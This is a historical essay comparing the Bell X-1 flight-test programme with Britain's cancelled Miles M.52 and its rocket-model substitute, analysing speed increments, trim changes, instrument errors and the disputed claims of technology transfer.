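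Flying high also reduced the force the pilot needed to move the controls. In the U.S. Air Force report, Williams calculated that a pull of 25.5 pounds, measured just past Mach 1 at 49,000 feet, would have been about 223 pounds at sea level.

Altitude and small speed increments therefore protect against different things. A pilot who accelerates from Mach 0.82 to Mach 1 in one flight may lose control as suddenly at 60,000 feet as at 30,000, since the shock waves form at about the same Mach number. He gets no more warning at the higher altitude, but his aircraft is more likely to stay intact, which gives him a chance to recover. Small increments give engineers a chance to notice trouble before it becomes severe, but don't reduce its severity if they miss the signs.

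Stanley and Sandstrom claimed that another advantage of the rocket was that it let an X-1 pilot explore speeds above Mach 0.8 while climbing. Most knowledge of flight at those speeds came from frightened pilots in dives, who could not stop gravity from accelerating them as they neared the ground. If an X-1 pilot disliked what he felt, he could shut down the engine and slow down at once. This made it easier to abandon a test, provided he noticed the problem in time and the aircraft behaved no worse while slowing down.

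The NACA's worries about flying so high were well founded:

- **High-speed stalls.** A wing stalls when the pilot demands more lift than it can give. By the rough calculation above, an X-1 at Mach 0.8 and 60,000 feet had almost no lift to spare, and with more fuel on board it could not have held its height at all. The thin air that kept the wing from breaking also brought it close to stalling.
- **Loss of cabin pressure.** Bell kept the cabin at 3 pounds per square inch above the outside air, which at 60,000 feet would have felt like about 32,000. If a seal failed, the pressure would drop to about 1 pound per square inch, too little to keep a pilot conscious for long even with an oxygen mask.
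- **The way down.** Soulé distrusted long glides because conditions might "change critically" between speeding up and slowing down. A pilot could then meet new trouble just as the loads were rising.

The Army flew lower than its draft had proposed, mostly at around 40,000 feet, and so gave up some of the protection of greater altitude. Even so, the dynamic pressure at Mach 1 and 40,000 feet is about 275 pounds per square foot, only a little above the 250 that Soulé reported for Mach 0.8 in Bell's flights. The Army could therefore go from the Mach 0.8 of Bell's flights to Mach 1 with little increase in the overall air load, although shock waves could still shift that load from one part of the aircraft to another.

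### Two programmes side by side

Henry Reid of Langley had already told the Army that he did not object to its taking part but disagreed with the accelerated programme. At a conference at Wright Field on 30 June and 1 July 1947, Soulé read out the NACA's predictions for higher speeds so quickly that the Army's note-taker could hardly write any of them down. He would not lend his only copy, which he said needed revision. The two sides nevertheless agreed to run separate programmes at the same time.

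| | Army | NACA |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | First X-1, with the thinner wing | Second X-1, with a 10 percent wing |
| Aim | Mach 1.1 in the shortest possible time | Detailed data throughout the transonic range |
| Next speed | Chosen after each flight | Planned increments |
| Main measurements at first | Airspeed, altitude, control positions, elevator force and vertical acceleration | The same, plus the other control forces, rotation, sideslip and structural loads |

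The Army's programme still depended on the NACA, which looked after the instruments on both aircraft, analysed the data and advised on every flight. The Army flew the B-29 and borrowed Frost from Bell for his knowledge of the X-1.

When the NACA's representatives asked to see the detailed test plan, Boyd's staff told them there wasn't one. The staff would set the height and Mach number of each flight after studying the data from the previous one and hearing what Yeager recommended. In the April draft, the increments above Mach 0.87 were already expected to depend on the pilot and the difficulties he met. Now the Army dropped the rest of the timetable too. Williams wrote in the U.S. Air Force report that on each flight the Army would increase the Mach number as much as it safely could.

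This rule had an advantage over a fixed series of eight flights at each speed, because the team could move quickly where the aircraft behaved well and slow down where it did not. But it worked only if the instruments did, and if someone was willing to slow down because of their readings. Yeager reported that the NACA's engineers told the crew what data they wanted and what to expect next, and that the crew then made the final decision. So the people who decided the size of each step were also the most eager to take it. Boyd seems to have seen this risk. He flew to Muroc in August, before the first powered flight, and told them, "Don't stretch the program by getting too eager on this thing."

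## The British choices: the Miles M.52 and models without pilots

In 1943 British officials ordered a piloted jet, the Miles M.52, meant to fly at 1,000 mph. In February 1946 they cancelled it and turned to pilotless rocket-driven models. Ben Lockspeiser, who directed scientific research at the Ministry of Aircraft Production and later at the Ministry of Supply, had a leading part in both decisions.

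### Where the 1,000 mph came from

Lockspeiser formed a Supersonic Committee in May 1943. The aviation history site Key.Aero traces this to a captured German engineer, who claimed that Germany had looked at an aircraft capable of well over 1,000 mph. In another version, a translator mistook 1,000 km/h, about 620 mph, for 1,000 mph. Germany had no supersonic aircraft. In either version, the British took their target speed from a rumour about the enemy, whereas the Americans had at least argued about how fast a research aircraft needed to go.

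Specification E.24/43 called for 1,000 mph in level flight and a climb to 36,000 feet in a minute and a half. At that height, 1,000 mph is about Mach 1.5, and the dynamic pressure is about 750 pounds per square foot, nearly three times that at Mach 1 and 40,000 feet.

### The wing, the tail, the engine and the capsule

Miles knew that bullets flew faster than sound. *On the aerodynamics of the Miles M.52 (E.24/43)* (Brinkworth, 2010) describes how the company combined advice on aerodynamics and ballistics. The design looked like a winged bullet, 33 feet long with a span of 27 feet.

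The wing was biconvex, with upper and lower surfaces that both curved outwards between a sharp front edge and a sharp rear edge. Its thickness was 7.5 percent of its width at the fuselage and 4.9 percent at the tip, thinner than either of the X-1's wings. In supersonic flight, a thin, sharp front edge causes much less drag than a blunt one, which pushes a strong shock wave ahead of it. At low speed, however, air separates easily from a sharp edge, so the wing gives little lift. The Engineer's *September 1946*, which looks back at the journal's article of that month, gives a touchdown speed of about 170 mph and a landing run of two miles.

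Miles designed the M.52 with an all-moving tail to prevent the loss of elevator control near Mach 1. Pivoting the whole surface changes the angle at which all of it meets the air, so the pilot keeps control even with a shock wave on the tail. Moving the tail takes a large force, so Miles planned to use powered controls, whereas the X-1's pilot moved his elevator by muscle.

Frank Whittle's company, Power Jets, was to supply the engine, a W.2/700 jet with about 2,000 pounds of thrust on the ground. That was far too little for 1,000 mph. Whittle's engineers therefore added a fan, driven by the exhaust, to draw in more air, and a duct behind it in which they would burn more fuel. The Engineer gives the output at full speed as 17,000 horsepower. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds a second, and 1,000 mph is 1,467 feet a second, so the thrust would have been:

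17,000 × 550 ÷ 1,467 = about 6,400 pounds

The M.52 could therefore reach its target only if the fan and the duct worked, and Power Jets was still developing both.

The pilot was to lie half-reclined in the pointed nose, with the engine's air intake in a ring around him. In an emergency he would fire explosive charges in the tubes that joined his cabin to the fuselage. Air pressure was supposed to push the cabin clear, and a parachute would slow it until he could bail out with his own.

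### What Miles and Farnborough tested first

The M.52's design was plainly a leap. The X-1's planners had tried to limit the number of untested features, but Miles accepted a new wing, tail control, kind of engine, intake and means of escape on one aircraft.

The company did test some of these parts separately. In August 1944 a Miles Falcon, a small propeller aircraft, flew with a full-size wooden copy of the M.52's wing, which raised its landing speed from 40 to 61 mph. Brinkworth's references include three Miles reports on these flights, covering the wing, then a biconvex tail with an ordinary elevator, then an all-moving tail. Miles changed one thing at a time, but the Falcon flew too slowly for shock waves to form.

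The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough, the government's main aircraft research centre, tested models of the M.52 in its wind tunnels and reported on high-speed tests in July 1945. The all-moving tail may also have been tested in fast flight. Eric Brown, the naval test pilot chosen by Farnborough to fly the M.52, said many years later that in the autumn of 1944 he had dived a Spitfire fitted with such a tail to Mach 0.86.

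The plan for the M.52's flights is known mainly from recollections. In a 2008 discussion, test pilots described a step-by-step programme at Farnborough that would have started without the afterburner and aimed for Mach 1.07 by the end of 1946. With the first version of its engine, the M.52 could not have reached Mach 1 in level flight, so its pilot could have approached the speed of sound only in a shallow dive. Bell's engineers had chosen a rocket partly so that their pilot would not have to dive.

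The stages of such a programme would have depended on the engine. The recollections include no increments like Williams's and no list of data to collect before going faster. Brown remembered being due to fly the aircraft in October 1946, which would have left less than three months to reach Mach 1.07, whereas the X-1 took about ten months to get from its first powered flight to Mach 1.06. If Brown's date is right, the M.52 was a leap in testing as well, although delays would probably have stretched the programme.

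### Lockspeiser's reasons for cancelling

The fullest official explanation is technical. In the Royal Aircraft Establishment's *Flight Trials of a Rocket-propelled Transonic Research Model* (1954), staff who had worked on the models gave three objections to the M.52:

- As knowledge accumulated, it became clear to them that the aircraft was unlikely to reach the speed of sound.
- Wind-tunnel tests showed a serious loss of stability in pitch at high subsonic speeds.
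- A pilot could not escape safely at high speed.

They also wrote that the ministry ordered the first models from Vickers-Armstrongs in 1945, before it cancelled the M.52. Doubts about the aircraft had therefore been growing for some time. Brinkworth lists an RAE report of November 1945 on wind-tunnel tests of the pilot's escape, so this objection was also under study three months before the cancellation.

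The account needs some caution, because it was finished in 1950, when the X-1 was known to have succeeded, and it came from the establishment whose performance estimates Miles had disputed. Its second objection can also be used to argue for a research aircraft, since it describes the same loss of stability as characteristic of all existing aircraft, and learning how to deal with that loss was a main reason for building one.

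Lockspeiser made his best-known remark about the models seven months after the cancellation, in the month when the ministry finally let Miles announce it. *Flying at Tremendous Speeds*, a report in a New Zealand newspaper, the Chronicle (Levin), on 7 September 1946, quoted him as saying that "we just have not the heart" to ask test pilots to fly until scientists knew precisely what happened at supersonic speeds. In October the Evening Star's *Supersonic Speeds* (1946) also gave the danger to pilots as the reason for using pilotless aircraft. A government white paper of 1955 called the risk of supersonic flight with a pilot "unacceptably high" given what was known in 1946.

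Pilot safety was thus the reason officials gave most consistently in public. They did not apply it to every aircraft, since from May 1946 the ministry let pilots fly the DH 108, which it had ordered for research at lower speeds. The X-1 was also hard to escape from, but the Americans accepted that risk.

Frank Miles, who ran the aircraft company, recalled that Lockspeiser gave him economic reasons for the cancellation instead, and added that aircraft would not fly supersonically for many years and perhaps never. Beermat and alertken (2018) discussed on a forum whether money was the real cause. Alertken, citing several books, pointed to Winston Churchill's instruction in January 1945 that munitions work should serve only projects with substantial operational value by the autumn of 1946. The M.52 had no such value. Alertken dismissed the concern for pilots as "smoke and spin", meant to protect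 Lockspeiser and Stafford Cripps, the minister who had backed Miles in 1943 and was still in the cabinet.

Churchill's instruction and Britain's poverty after the war make the financial explanation plausible. alertken infers that the technical explanation was a cover story, but the wind tunnel and escape tests of 1945 are evidence against this, because engineers had recorded technical worries before anyone needed an excuse.

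The evidence for German influence is weaker. Scott (2004), in *First UK Supersonic Pilot*, repeats a common explanation that captured data on swept wings persuaded officials that a straight-winged aircraft was foolish and possibly fatal. The ministry was interested in swept wings, but the RAE's account of the cancellation does not give them as a reason, and the RAE's first models copied the M.52's straight wing.

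The documents therefore support the view that technical doubts and fear for the pilot were real reasons for cancelling the M.52. A shortage of money probably made it easier to cancel the project in February 1946, but the evidence that money was the deciding reason comes from recollections and later arguments.

### The rocket models

The engineers on the model programme first expected to build each model in weeks and power it with existing solid-fuel rockets. These proved too small, and attempts to get enough thrust from two of them failed after several months. The engineers then chose a liquid-fuel rocket based on German work. The longer flight required an autopilot, which they adapted from the German V1 flying bomb, and a radio to send back the measurements. Royal Aircraft Establishment staff later blamed the choice of a liquid-fuel rocket for the end of the programme, because it turned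 a simple test body into a complicated miniature aeroplane that took months to build.

Each model was three-tenths the size of the M.52 and weighed about 900 pounds. A Mosquito bomber would carry it to about 36,000 feet near the Scilly Isles, off the south-western tip of England, and drop it. The ministry had hoped for 24 flights with six arrangements of wings and controls.

In April 1947 Lockspeiser told a press conference that scientists knew all about an aeroplane's behaviour up to four-fifths of the speed of sound, but that nobody knew what happened in the transonic stage. The Gisborne Herald's *Robot Rocket Plane* (1947) reported that the scientists expected to fly a model at 900 mph within a few weeks, but it took them more than 17 months.

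Vickers and the RAE completed three models:

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| A1 | During a radio check in 1947 the Mosquito entered a storm cloud at 22,000 feet and went out of control. The model broke away and fell into the Bristol Channel. |
| A2 | On 8 October 1947 it rolled onto its back after release. The motor failed to start properly, and an explosion destroyed the model. |
| A3 | On 9 October 1948 it reached about Mach 1.38. |

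Six days after the loss of A2, Yeager flew the X-1 past Mach 1. The RAE spent the next year finding out why the motor would not light, and made no progress on aerodynamic research in that time. The two fuels were supposed to ignite on contact, but the cold and low pressure at high altitude delayed ignition. The engineers dropped wingless bodies from the Mosquito to test the motor. One lit at 25,000 feet, but at 35,000 feet an explosion blew off much of the rear fuselage. Adding a torch that burned for three seconds solved the problem.

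The third model fell away cleanly at just under Mach 0.5, and its motor started six seconds later. It passed Mach 1.10 about 33 seconds after release and reached its highest speed at 62 seconds. The mechanism that should have dived it into the sea did not move the tail far enough, and the model flew on westwards over the Atlantic. Ground radar had locked on to the Mosquito by mistake. *Rowland White Shares the Saga of the Mosquito in Britain’s Lost Race* (White, 2026) dates the flight to 10 October, but the RAE's own report, which is the better authority, gives 9 October.

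By then the RAE had decided to end the programme. A piloted aircraft had achieved the programme's first aim, and small solid-fuel rockets fired from the ground were producing better data with much less work. The staff complained that each model took months to prepare for an active life of only 100 seconds, and concluded that the results did not justify the effort. Langley's rocket group fired hundreds of simpler models in about the same period.

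The programme also put people in danger. After the storm, the Mosquito had fallen some 14,000 feet by the time its crew regained control at about 8,000 feet. On the morning of the second launch, the ground crew found rocket fluid leaking into the combustion chamber and replaced the faulty seals while the model was fully fuelled. The report admits that the team should have been prudent and cancelled the flight.

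### What a model could show

In the October 1948 flight, the model's drag coefficient, which adjusts drag for size and air load, rose to as much as five times its low-speed value. The tail angle closely matched predictions from low-speed wind-tunnel tests up to about Mach 0.9. Between Mach 0.9 and 1.15, the autopilot set the tail to push the nose down more than those tests predicted, and above Mach 1.15 it set the tail to hold the nose up more. A pilot would probably have had to push the control column and then pull it.

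The flight showed that a model of this shape, under automatic control, could pass through the transonic range without breaking up or tumbling. It did not test whether a pilot would notice a trim change in time, have the strength to correct it, or make it worse by correcting too much. The autopilot moved the tail by a fixed rule based on the model's attitude and height. The model oscillated slightly throughout the supersonic part of the flight. The engineers had feared beforehand that the autopilot might amplify such oscillations, and a human pilot would have reacted to them differently.

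The flight also did not settle the question of stability that had counted against the M.52. The engineers needed a second flight, with the centre of gravity in a different place, to measure how strongly the model tended to return to steady flight, but they never made one.

Models were attractive because they did not have to approach Mach 1 in small steps. A model could go from less than Mach 0.5 to well past Mach 1 in half a minute, and its loss would kill no one. But that approach needs models that can be lost without much expense or delay. When one failure causes a year's delay, engineers learn little from each attempt and cannot make many. Three such models could never have met Lockspeiser's condition that scientists should know precisely what happened before a pilot flew.

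After the cancellation, Miles had proposed a full-size M.52 with a German rocket engine, automatic controls and no pilot as a compromise, but the ministry refused. The aircraft would have removed the uncertainties of scale, but engineers would have learned as little from it as from the models about how a pilot could control the aircraft, and each loss would have been far more expensive.

### Whether the M.52 would have worked

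Brown believed for the rest of his life that the cancellation had deprived him of the first supersonic flight. White shares much of his view and takes the model's Mach 1.38 as proof that the original design was sound. The X-1's success also supports their case, because it showed that an aircraft with a thin, straight wing could pass Mach 1 with its pilot still in control.

The model is poor evidence about the engine, though. It used a rocket and had no ring-shaped air intake, and the RAE could not separate the drag of its body from that of its wings. Brinkworth found that Miles and the RAE had disagreed about the M.52's performance because they estimated the drag of the fuselage differently, and a model without the intake could not show which estimate was right.

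It also had more thrust for its size. The Gisborne Herald gives its power as 2,000 horsepower, which at 900 mph is about 830 pounds of thrust. At the same speed and height, drag grows roughly with surface area, or the square of the length. An aircraft ten-thirds as long would need this much thrust to match the model:

830 × (10 ÷ 3)² = about 9,200 pounds

Even the 6,400 pounds implied by The Engineer's figure falls well short of that. The comparison is rough, and steady flight at Mach 1.38 would have taken less thrust, because the rocket was still accelerating the model when its fuel ran out. But the model's speed does not show that the M.52 could have reached Mach 1.38.

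In *Miles M.52 transonic research aircraft*, a thread that PMN1 opened on an aviation forum, contributors raise other doubts. One quotes a thrust of 3,175 pounds with extra fuel burning, and doubts that it would have been enough for Mach 1.5. The same contributor questions whether the escape capsule would have separated cleanly. Another doubts that British suppliers could, or would, have produced the powered tail controls for a single research aircraft. Morien Morgan, a senior government aircraft engineer, had a low opinion of Miles, which he called "very good at biffing out small cardboard" aircraft.

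It is also uncertain how close the M.52 was to flying. Popular accounts describe the first aircraft as 82 percent complete. But according to Brown's summary of an American report of July 1946, the first airframe had been destroyed in strength tests and the second was unassembled, with about 90 percent of its parts made. Neither figure includes the work left on the engine.

Brinkworth's conclusion is the most balanced. He thinks the airframe had a fair chance of being stable and controllable throughout its specified range, and that the M.52 could have supplied vital transonic and early supersonic data when there was no other source. It would have needed further engine development to reach its full potential. The M.52 would therefore quite likely have been a useful research aircraft, but it was very unlikely to reach 1,000 mph in level flight by the end of 1946. It is unclear whether it would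 have passed Mach 1 before the X-1, because nobody had the chance to test the engine or the timetable.

### What reached Bell, and when

Brown and Dennis Bancroft, Miles's chief aerodynamicist, also believed that Britain had given away the M.52's secrets. According to The Engineer, Bancroft said that Bell received the drawings and research under a 1944 exchange agreement and that the Americans sent nothing back. Brown wrote that representatives of the Army Air Forces, the NACA and Bell visited Miles that autumn. He thought the all-moving tail later made the X-1 controllable.

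A contributor to *Miles M.52 and the X-1* (2016), a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, argues that the visit never took place. The first foreigner to study the project, in this account, was Clark Millikan, an aerodynamicist from the California Institute of Technology, in June 1945. Millikan took no drawings away and had to sketch the aircraft from memory. He told the US Navy that the design had "little to offer U.S. designers", though the thin wing, powered controls and all-moving tail might be of interest. Brinkworth dates the draft of Millikan's report to June 1946, but 1945 fits better because Millikan described a project still receiving British support.

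The date matters because only an early transfer could have shaped the X-1:

| Claimed contact with the M.52 | Evidence | The X-1 at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1944: a briefing for the NACA | An unsourced claim in the thread that PMN1 opened | The NACA and the services were still discussing a research aircraft |
| Autumn 1944: a visit to Miles | Brown's later account | Bell had no contract |
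| June 1945: Millikan's visit | His report | Bell had held the contract since March |
| Early 1946: Britain hands over the company's research | White's account | The first X-1 was already gliding |
| July 1946: two American officers tour the factory | Their report | Bell was preparing for powered flight |

On another forum, Medcalf argues that the Americans had plenty of time to study the M.52's data and improve their own design. But he too dates the transfer to early 1946, and according to NASA, officials had already inspected a full-size mock-up of the X-1 in October 1945. Engineers could still alter the aircraft after that, but its shape and tail were already settled.

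The visit of autumn 1944 would have come early enough, so the dispute depends largely on Brown's memory. He dated the transfer to August in one passage and to the autumn in another. He also wrote that the US Air Force was founded on the day of Yeager's flight, but it had been founded almost four weeks earlier. Neither mistake disproves the visit, but a claim this important needs a record from the time, such as a list of the visitors or of the drawings they took.

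Brown wrote that the X-1's engineers fitted an all-moving tail before the flight of October 1947, but the aircraft always had an adjustable stabilizer with a separate elevator. The NACA recommended that arrangement in December 1944. Brinkworth lists a report that the NACA issued in March 1945, three months before Millikan's visit, on its own flight research with an all-moving tail. The PPRuNe contributor suggests that Brown may have confused the story with a repair to the second X-1. An explosion damaged that aircraft's tail in June 1947, and Bell replaced it with the tail of the third X-1.

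Both tails let a pilot tilt the front surface in flight. But the Americans were already working on movable tails before the first documented visit, and both companies had borrowed the bullet shape from ballistics. An earlier exchange of ideas is possible. On the available evidence, British data probably did not determine the X-1's design, and the claim that it supplied the tail is wrong.

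## The X-1's steps from Mach 0.8 to Mach 1.06

On 9 December 1946, after four glides in the second X-1, Bell's pilot Chalmers Goodlin made his first powered flight. He climbed to 35,000 feet on no more than two of the engine's four chambers and reached Mach 0.795. At a lower altitude he briefly lit all four, heard what he called an "ungodly howl", and shut them off at once. A small engine fire burned some wiring and instruments. By the end of February 1947 he had made 12 powered flights, but his top speed had risen only to Mach 0.828.

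Goodlin spent most of his flights exploring loads and handling at speeds he had already reached. In the flight log *XS-1*, Wade (2001) lists nine flights to find the buffet boundary, the combinations of speed and lift at which buffeting begins. On other flights, Goodlin tested stalls or calibrated the airspeed instruments. Bell made 15 glides, including the ten in Florida, and 22 powered flights. Engineers learned a lot from them about how the aircraft behaved below Mach 0.83. But shock waves had little effect on it at those speeds, so more flights there could not have shown how it would behave at Mach 0.9.

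### Yeager's nine powered flights

Charles Yeager began with three glides in the first X-1 in August 1947. He rolled the aircraft, spun it and fought a mock dogfight with the jet that accompanied him. He then waited three weeks while the ground crew found the parts to install the engine. Young reconstructs the powered flights that followed, largely from Yeager's own reports and messages sent at the time:

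| Date (1947) | Planned Mach number | Indicated | Corrected | What the flight revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August | No more than 0.82 | Not given | 0.85? | The engine cut out at zero g; almost no usable data |
| 4 September | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.865 | 0.89 | Light buffeting and a heavy right wing from about 0.87 |
| 8 September | Repeat of 4 September | 0.88 | Not given | More buffeting than predicted above 2 g; the nose tended to rise |
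| 10 September | Around 0.90 | Not given | 0.91? | Flight instruments failed, and Yeager stopped early |
| 12 September | Around 0.90 | Not given | 0.92? | Nose-up trim change at 0.90; stronger buffeting at 0.92 |
| 3 October | Not given | 0.88 | About 0.92 | A faster stabilizer motor upset the aircraft; holding the wings level took half the available aileron |
| 8 October | Not given | 0.925 | 0.945 | Full back stick could not stall the aircraft at an indicated 0.88; nose-down trim change at about 0.94 |
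| 10 October | Not given | 0.94 | 0.957, later 0.997 | Loss of elevator control |
| 14 October | Indicated 0.96, unless sure that more was safe | 0.98, then off the scale | 1.06 | Control past Mach 1, without violent buffeting |

The question marks show where Young gives a single Mach number without saying whether it is indicated or corrected.

### Three trim changes by Mach 0.92

NACA engineers Drake, McLaughlin and Goodman analysed the records of the flights up to Mach 0.92 in *Results Obtained During Accelerated Transonic Tests of the Bell XS-1 Airplane*. They reported that the nose tended to drop near Mach 0.80, rise above 0.87 and drop again at 0.92. The elevator lost about half its effectiveness between Mach 0.70 and 0.87, but most of the trim change came from the wing and fuselage.

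Yeager had little trouble with these changes. He had to move the elevator through about 4 degrees to stay level, but the force he needed varied by only about 10 pounds, because the elevator averaged less than six inches from front to back and the air at 30,000 feet was thin. Pilots of conventional fighters had usually stopped at the first trim change because the forces were too large. Drake and colleagues thought that pilots would probably object to the same behaviour at a lower altitude or in a larger aircraft.

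The speed at which Yeager felt he had to stop also depended on the stabilizer setting. At one setting, he decided not to go past Mach 0.88 because of the large forces and the forward position of the control column. With the stabilizer at 2.2 degrees, he went on to Mach 0.92.

Young describes the buffeting as quite severe at Mach 0.92, while Drake and colleagues call it very mild and report small loads on the tail. The measured loads are better evidence of the danger to the structure, though they were small partly because Yeager was flying so high.

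Pressure measurements in 1948 explained why the trim kept reversing. A wing's centre of pressure is the point at which its lift effectively acts. If it moves back, the nose tends to drop, and if it moves forward, the nose tends to rise. In the NACA conference papers, De Beeler located it at the middle of one of the first X-1's wings, as a percentage of the distance from the front edge to the rear:

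| Mach number | Centre of pressure |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25 percent |
| 0.85 | 41 percent |
| 0.88 | 25 percent |
| 0.95 | 48 percent |
| 1.25 | 51 percent |

The shock wave on top of the wing moved back first, which shifted the lift backward. It then stayed almost still while a second shock wave formed underneath and moved back, which shifted the lift forward again. Finally, both moved towards the rear edge. These changes happened in the same order as the trim changes, though not at exactly the same speeds.

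### Whether one step predicted the next

Between Mach 0.85 and 0.88 the centre of pressure moved forward by 16 percent of the wing's width, or about nine inches at that point on the wing. The increments in Walter Williams's plan were the same size, Mach 0.03. An engineer who had measured the lift moving back between Mach 0.83 and 0.86 would naturally have expected it to move further back by Mach 0.89, but it moved forward.

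Other trends were just as misleading. Buffeting grew stronger up to Mach 0.92, but on 8 October Yeager found that it eased above an indicated 0.90. The right wing began to feel heavy at about Mach 0.85, and by 0.92 he was using half of his aileron, the hinged surface that rolls the aircraft, to hold it up. If that trend had continued in a straight line, he would have run out of aileron at:

0.85 + 2 × (0.92 − 0.85) = Mach 0.99

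But he flew well past that speed, and pilots later reported that the ailerons stayed effective throughout. The engineers never found a simple cause. They suspected that the air was lifting a spoiler, a movable plate on top of the wing, but bolting the spoilers down made no difference.

The elevator was the main exception. It became steadily less effective as speed rose, and this trend gave warning of the loss of control on 10 October.

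Model tests were a better guide to the trim changes than the previous flight was. Drake and colleagues found that the flight data broadly agreed with results from Langley's 8-foot tunnel and from wing-flow tests of X-1 models. Most of the difficulties engineers had expected appeared. This agreement is better than one might expect, given that different methods had produced conflicting results for the NACA in 1947. It also weakens the case for relying on small steps alone, because the engineers knew roughly what to look for before Yeager took off. But above about Mach 0.92 they had no ground data they trusted, and Yeager's two largest steps came after that point.

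Instruments were nevertheless essential to show what had happened at the speed just reached. After the flight of 4 September, Yeager reported that the nose had tended to drop from about Mach 0.87. Four days later, the measurements showed that it had begun to rise. Even a very good pilot could miss the start of a new trim change while feeling the end of the previous one.

### Turns as a preview

Yeager had his own way of predicting how the X-1 would behave at higher speeds. While testing the P-84, a new jet fighter, he had found that it shook and pitched up and down in level flight at about Mach 0.82. At Mach 0.76 it flew smoothly in level flight, but he felt the same effects when he rolled into a turn of about 3 g. In the X-1, when he reached the highest Mach number planned for a flight, he would roll and pull about 3 g to find out what he might meet in level flight on the next one.

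The method works because a hard turn demands more lift. At 3 g the wing has to carry three times the aircraft's weight, so it meets the air at a steeper angle. Air then runs faster over the top, and the shock wave there grows stronger, much as it would if the aircraft flew faster. For an X-1 weighing 10,000 pounds at Mach 0.88 and 30,000 feet, the dynamic pressure is about 340 pounds per square foot and the lift coefficients are:

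- In level flight: 10,000 ÷ (340 × 130) = 0.23
- In a 3 g turn: 3 × 0.23 = 0.69

A pilot could also end this kind of preview quickly, because easing his pull on the control column reduced the lift in a moment, while slowing down took longer.

On 8 September Yeager pulled 2.5 g in a turn at an indicated Mach 0.88. The records showed heavier buffeting than predicted and a tendency for the nose to rise, but nobody was sure whether this meant a trim change he could easily correct or a violent one that would throw the aircraft out of control. The team therefore decided to spend the next two flights around Mach 0.90, where the nose did rise. On 3 October, however, an indicated 0.88 turned out to be about Mach 0.92. If the error was similar on 8 September, Yeager had already passed the speed at which the nose began to rise, and the turn may have shown the nose-up change itself rather than an early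 sign of it.

In a turn, the wing meets the air at a steeper angle, which speeds up the air above it but slows the air below, whereas faster flight speeds up both. A turn was therefore a poor way to preview effects that depended on the shock wave under the wing. It also could not properly reproduce effects at the tail, because the air reaching the tail was still moving at roughly the lower flight speed.

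The preview also required enough elevator control to pull the turn. On 8 October Yeager tried to stall the X-1 at an indicated Mach 0.88 and 40,000 feet but could not, even with the control column fully back. He could no longer use the preview as he approached the speeds where he most needed it, but he flew faster two days later.

### A slow instrument and fast steps

The pilot's airspeed instruments measured the surrounding air pressure through holes in a boom on the nose. The holes were only 0.6 of a fuselage diameter ahead of the aircraft, where the approaching nose had already raised the pressure. This made the impact pressure seem lower than it was, so the instruments read low.

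Milton McLaughlin's paper in the NACA collection gives the error as about 6 percent of the impact pressure at low speeds, rising to 15 percent at around Mach 1.07. The error then fell almost to zero as the shock wave in front of the nose moved back past the holes. By these figures, an instrument would show about 0.85 at a true Mach 0.89, and 0.94 at a true Mach 1.07. Yeager's readings were also too low, but by somewhat less. McLaughlin calculated that a boom 7.8 feet long, nearly three times the actual length, would have kept the low-speed error to 2 percent.

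The pressure error explains the difference better than lag, the time an instrument takes to respond. *The History of Chuck Yeager*, a page on the pilot's website, attributes the difference to lag. Lag may have added to the error while the X-1 was accelerating, but it would disappear in steady flight and would make the instrument read high while the aircraft slowed down.

The same error may explain why the needle wavered at 0.98 on Yeager's flight of 14 October, then went off the scale. He estimated that he had reached Mach 1.05. Four days earlier, an indicated 0.94 had meant a true Mach 0.997, so he was almost certainly supersonic before the needle jumped. It probably jumped when the shock wave passed the holes and the instrument began to read correctly.

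Because the error grew with speed, the X-1 took larger steps than its pilot could see. Between 8 and 10 October the top speed rose as follows:

- On the pilot's instrument: 0.940 − 0.925 = 0.015
- After correction: 0.997 − 0.945 = 0.052

The engineers did not know straight away that the flight of 10 October had reached Mach 0.997. They first corrected the figure to 0.957, which made the step look like little more than a hundredth of a Mach number, and reached 0.997 only after working through the weekend. The lack of a firm calibration for such speeds may have been part of the difficulty. The calibration that Drake and colleagues published, made by tracking the aircraft with radar, stopped at Mach 0.92. Yeager had flown on 8 and 10 October. If he had flown again two days later, he would have taken off before anyone knew how close he was to Mach 1.

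For 14 October the engineers advised Yeager not to pass an indicated Mach 0.96, only 0.02 above his last reading, unless he was certain it was safe. But if the error was as large as it had been on 10 October, an indicated 0.96 meant about Mach 1.02, which was already past the speed of sound. He exceeded the engineers' limit, and the corrected step was 0.063, the largest of the programme.

The engine also made precise steps difficult, because each chamber gave either about 1,500 pounds of thrust or none. On 4 September the pilot held Mach 0.84 on one chamber for about a minute, then lit a second and reached an indicated 0.865 "very fast". An extra 1,500 pounds of thrust accelerates a 10,000-pound aircraft at 0.15 g, or about Mach 0.005 every second at 30,000 feet if drag stays the same. At that rate, one of Williams's increments would have taken about six seconds, during which the pilot had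 to notice the speed on an instrument that read low, decide to stop and reach the switch.

### Departures from the plan

Yeager broke the plan on his first powered flight. Colonel Albert Boyd had told him to stay below Mach 0.82, and senior officers from Wright Field had come to watch. While testing the engine's chambers one by one, Yeager rolled the aircraft, and the loss of weight in the oxygen tank shut the engine down. He relit it and climbed to about 45,000 feet. Then he switched the engine off and dived towards the airfield, reaching about Mach 0.8, to "show the brass down there a real airplane". He levelled out 2,700 feet above the runway, lit all four chambers and climbed almost vertically, reaching Mach 0.85 at about 30,000 feet.

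The extra Mach 0.03 was probably less dangerous than the dive. The runway is about 2,300 feet above sea level. If Yeager was still flying at Mach 0.8 when he levelled out, the dynamic pressure was about 790 pounds per square foot, nearly three times its value at Mach 1 and 40,000 feet. The Army's whole approach depended on the lower dynamic pressure at high altitude, which Yeager gave up by diving.

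Boyd ordered Yeager to explain in writing why he had exceeded the limit "in violation of my direct orders". Yeager blamed "the excited condition of the undersigned" and promised that the team took safety seriously. Boyd had grounded pilots for much less, but he kept Yeager on the programme. The reprimand seems to have worked, since Young records no similar stunt on the later powered flights.

The flight also produced almost no data, because the radio telemetry failed and the film of the instrument panel was overexposed. The NACA therefore asked Yeager to stay between Mach 0.80 and 0.85 on the second flight. He collected data in that range but then went on to Mach 0.89, and the telemetry failed again. In two flights, the Army had gone well beyond Bell's top speed with very little data.

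This time the team stopped and repeated the flight, which was the clearest case of the NACA's method prevailing. But Yeager flew faster on the repeat, reaching an indicated Mach 0.88 instead of 0.865, so he probably set another record while collecting the missing data.

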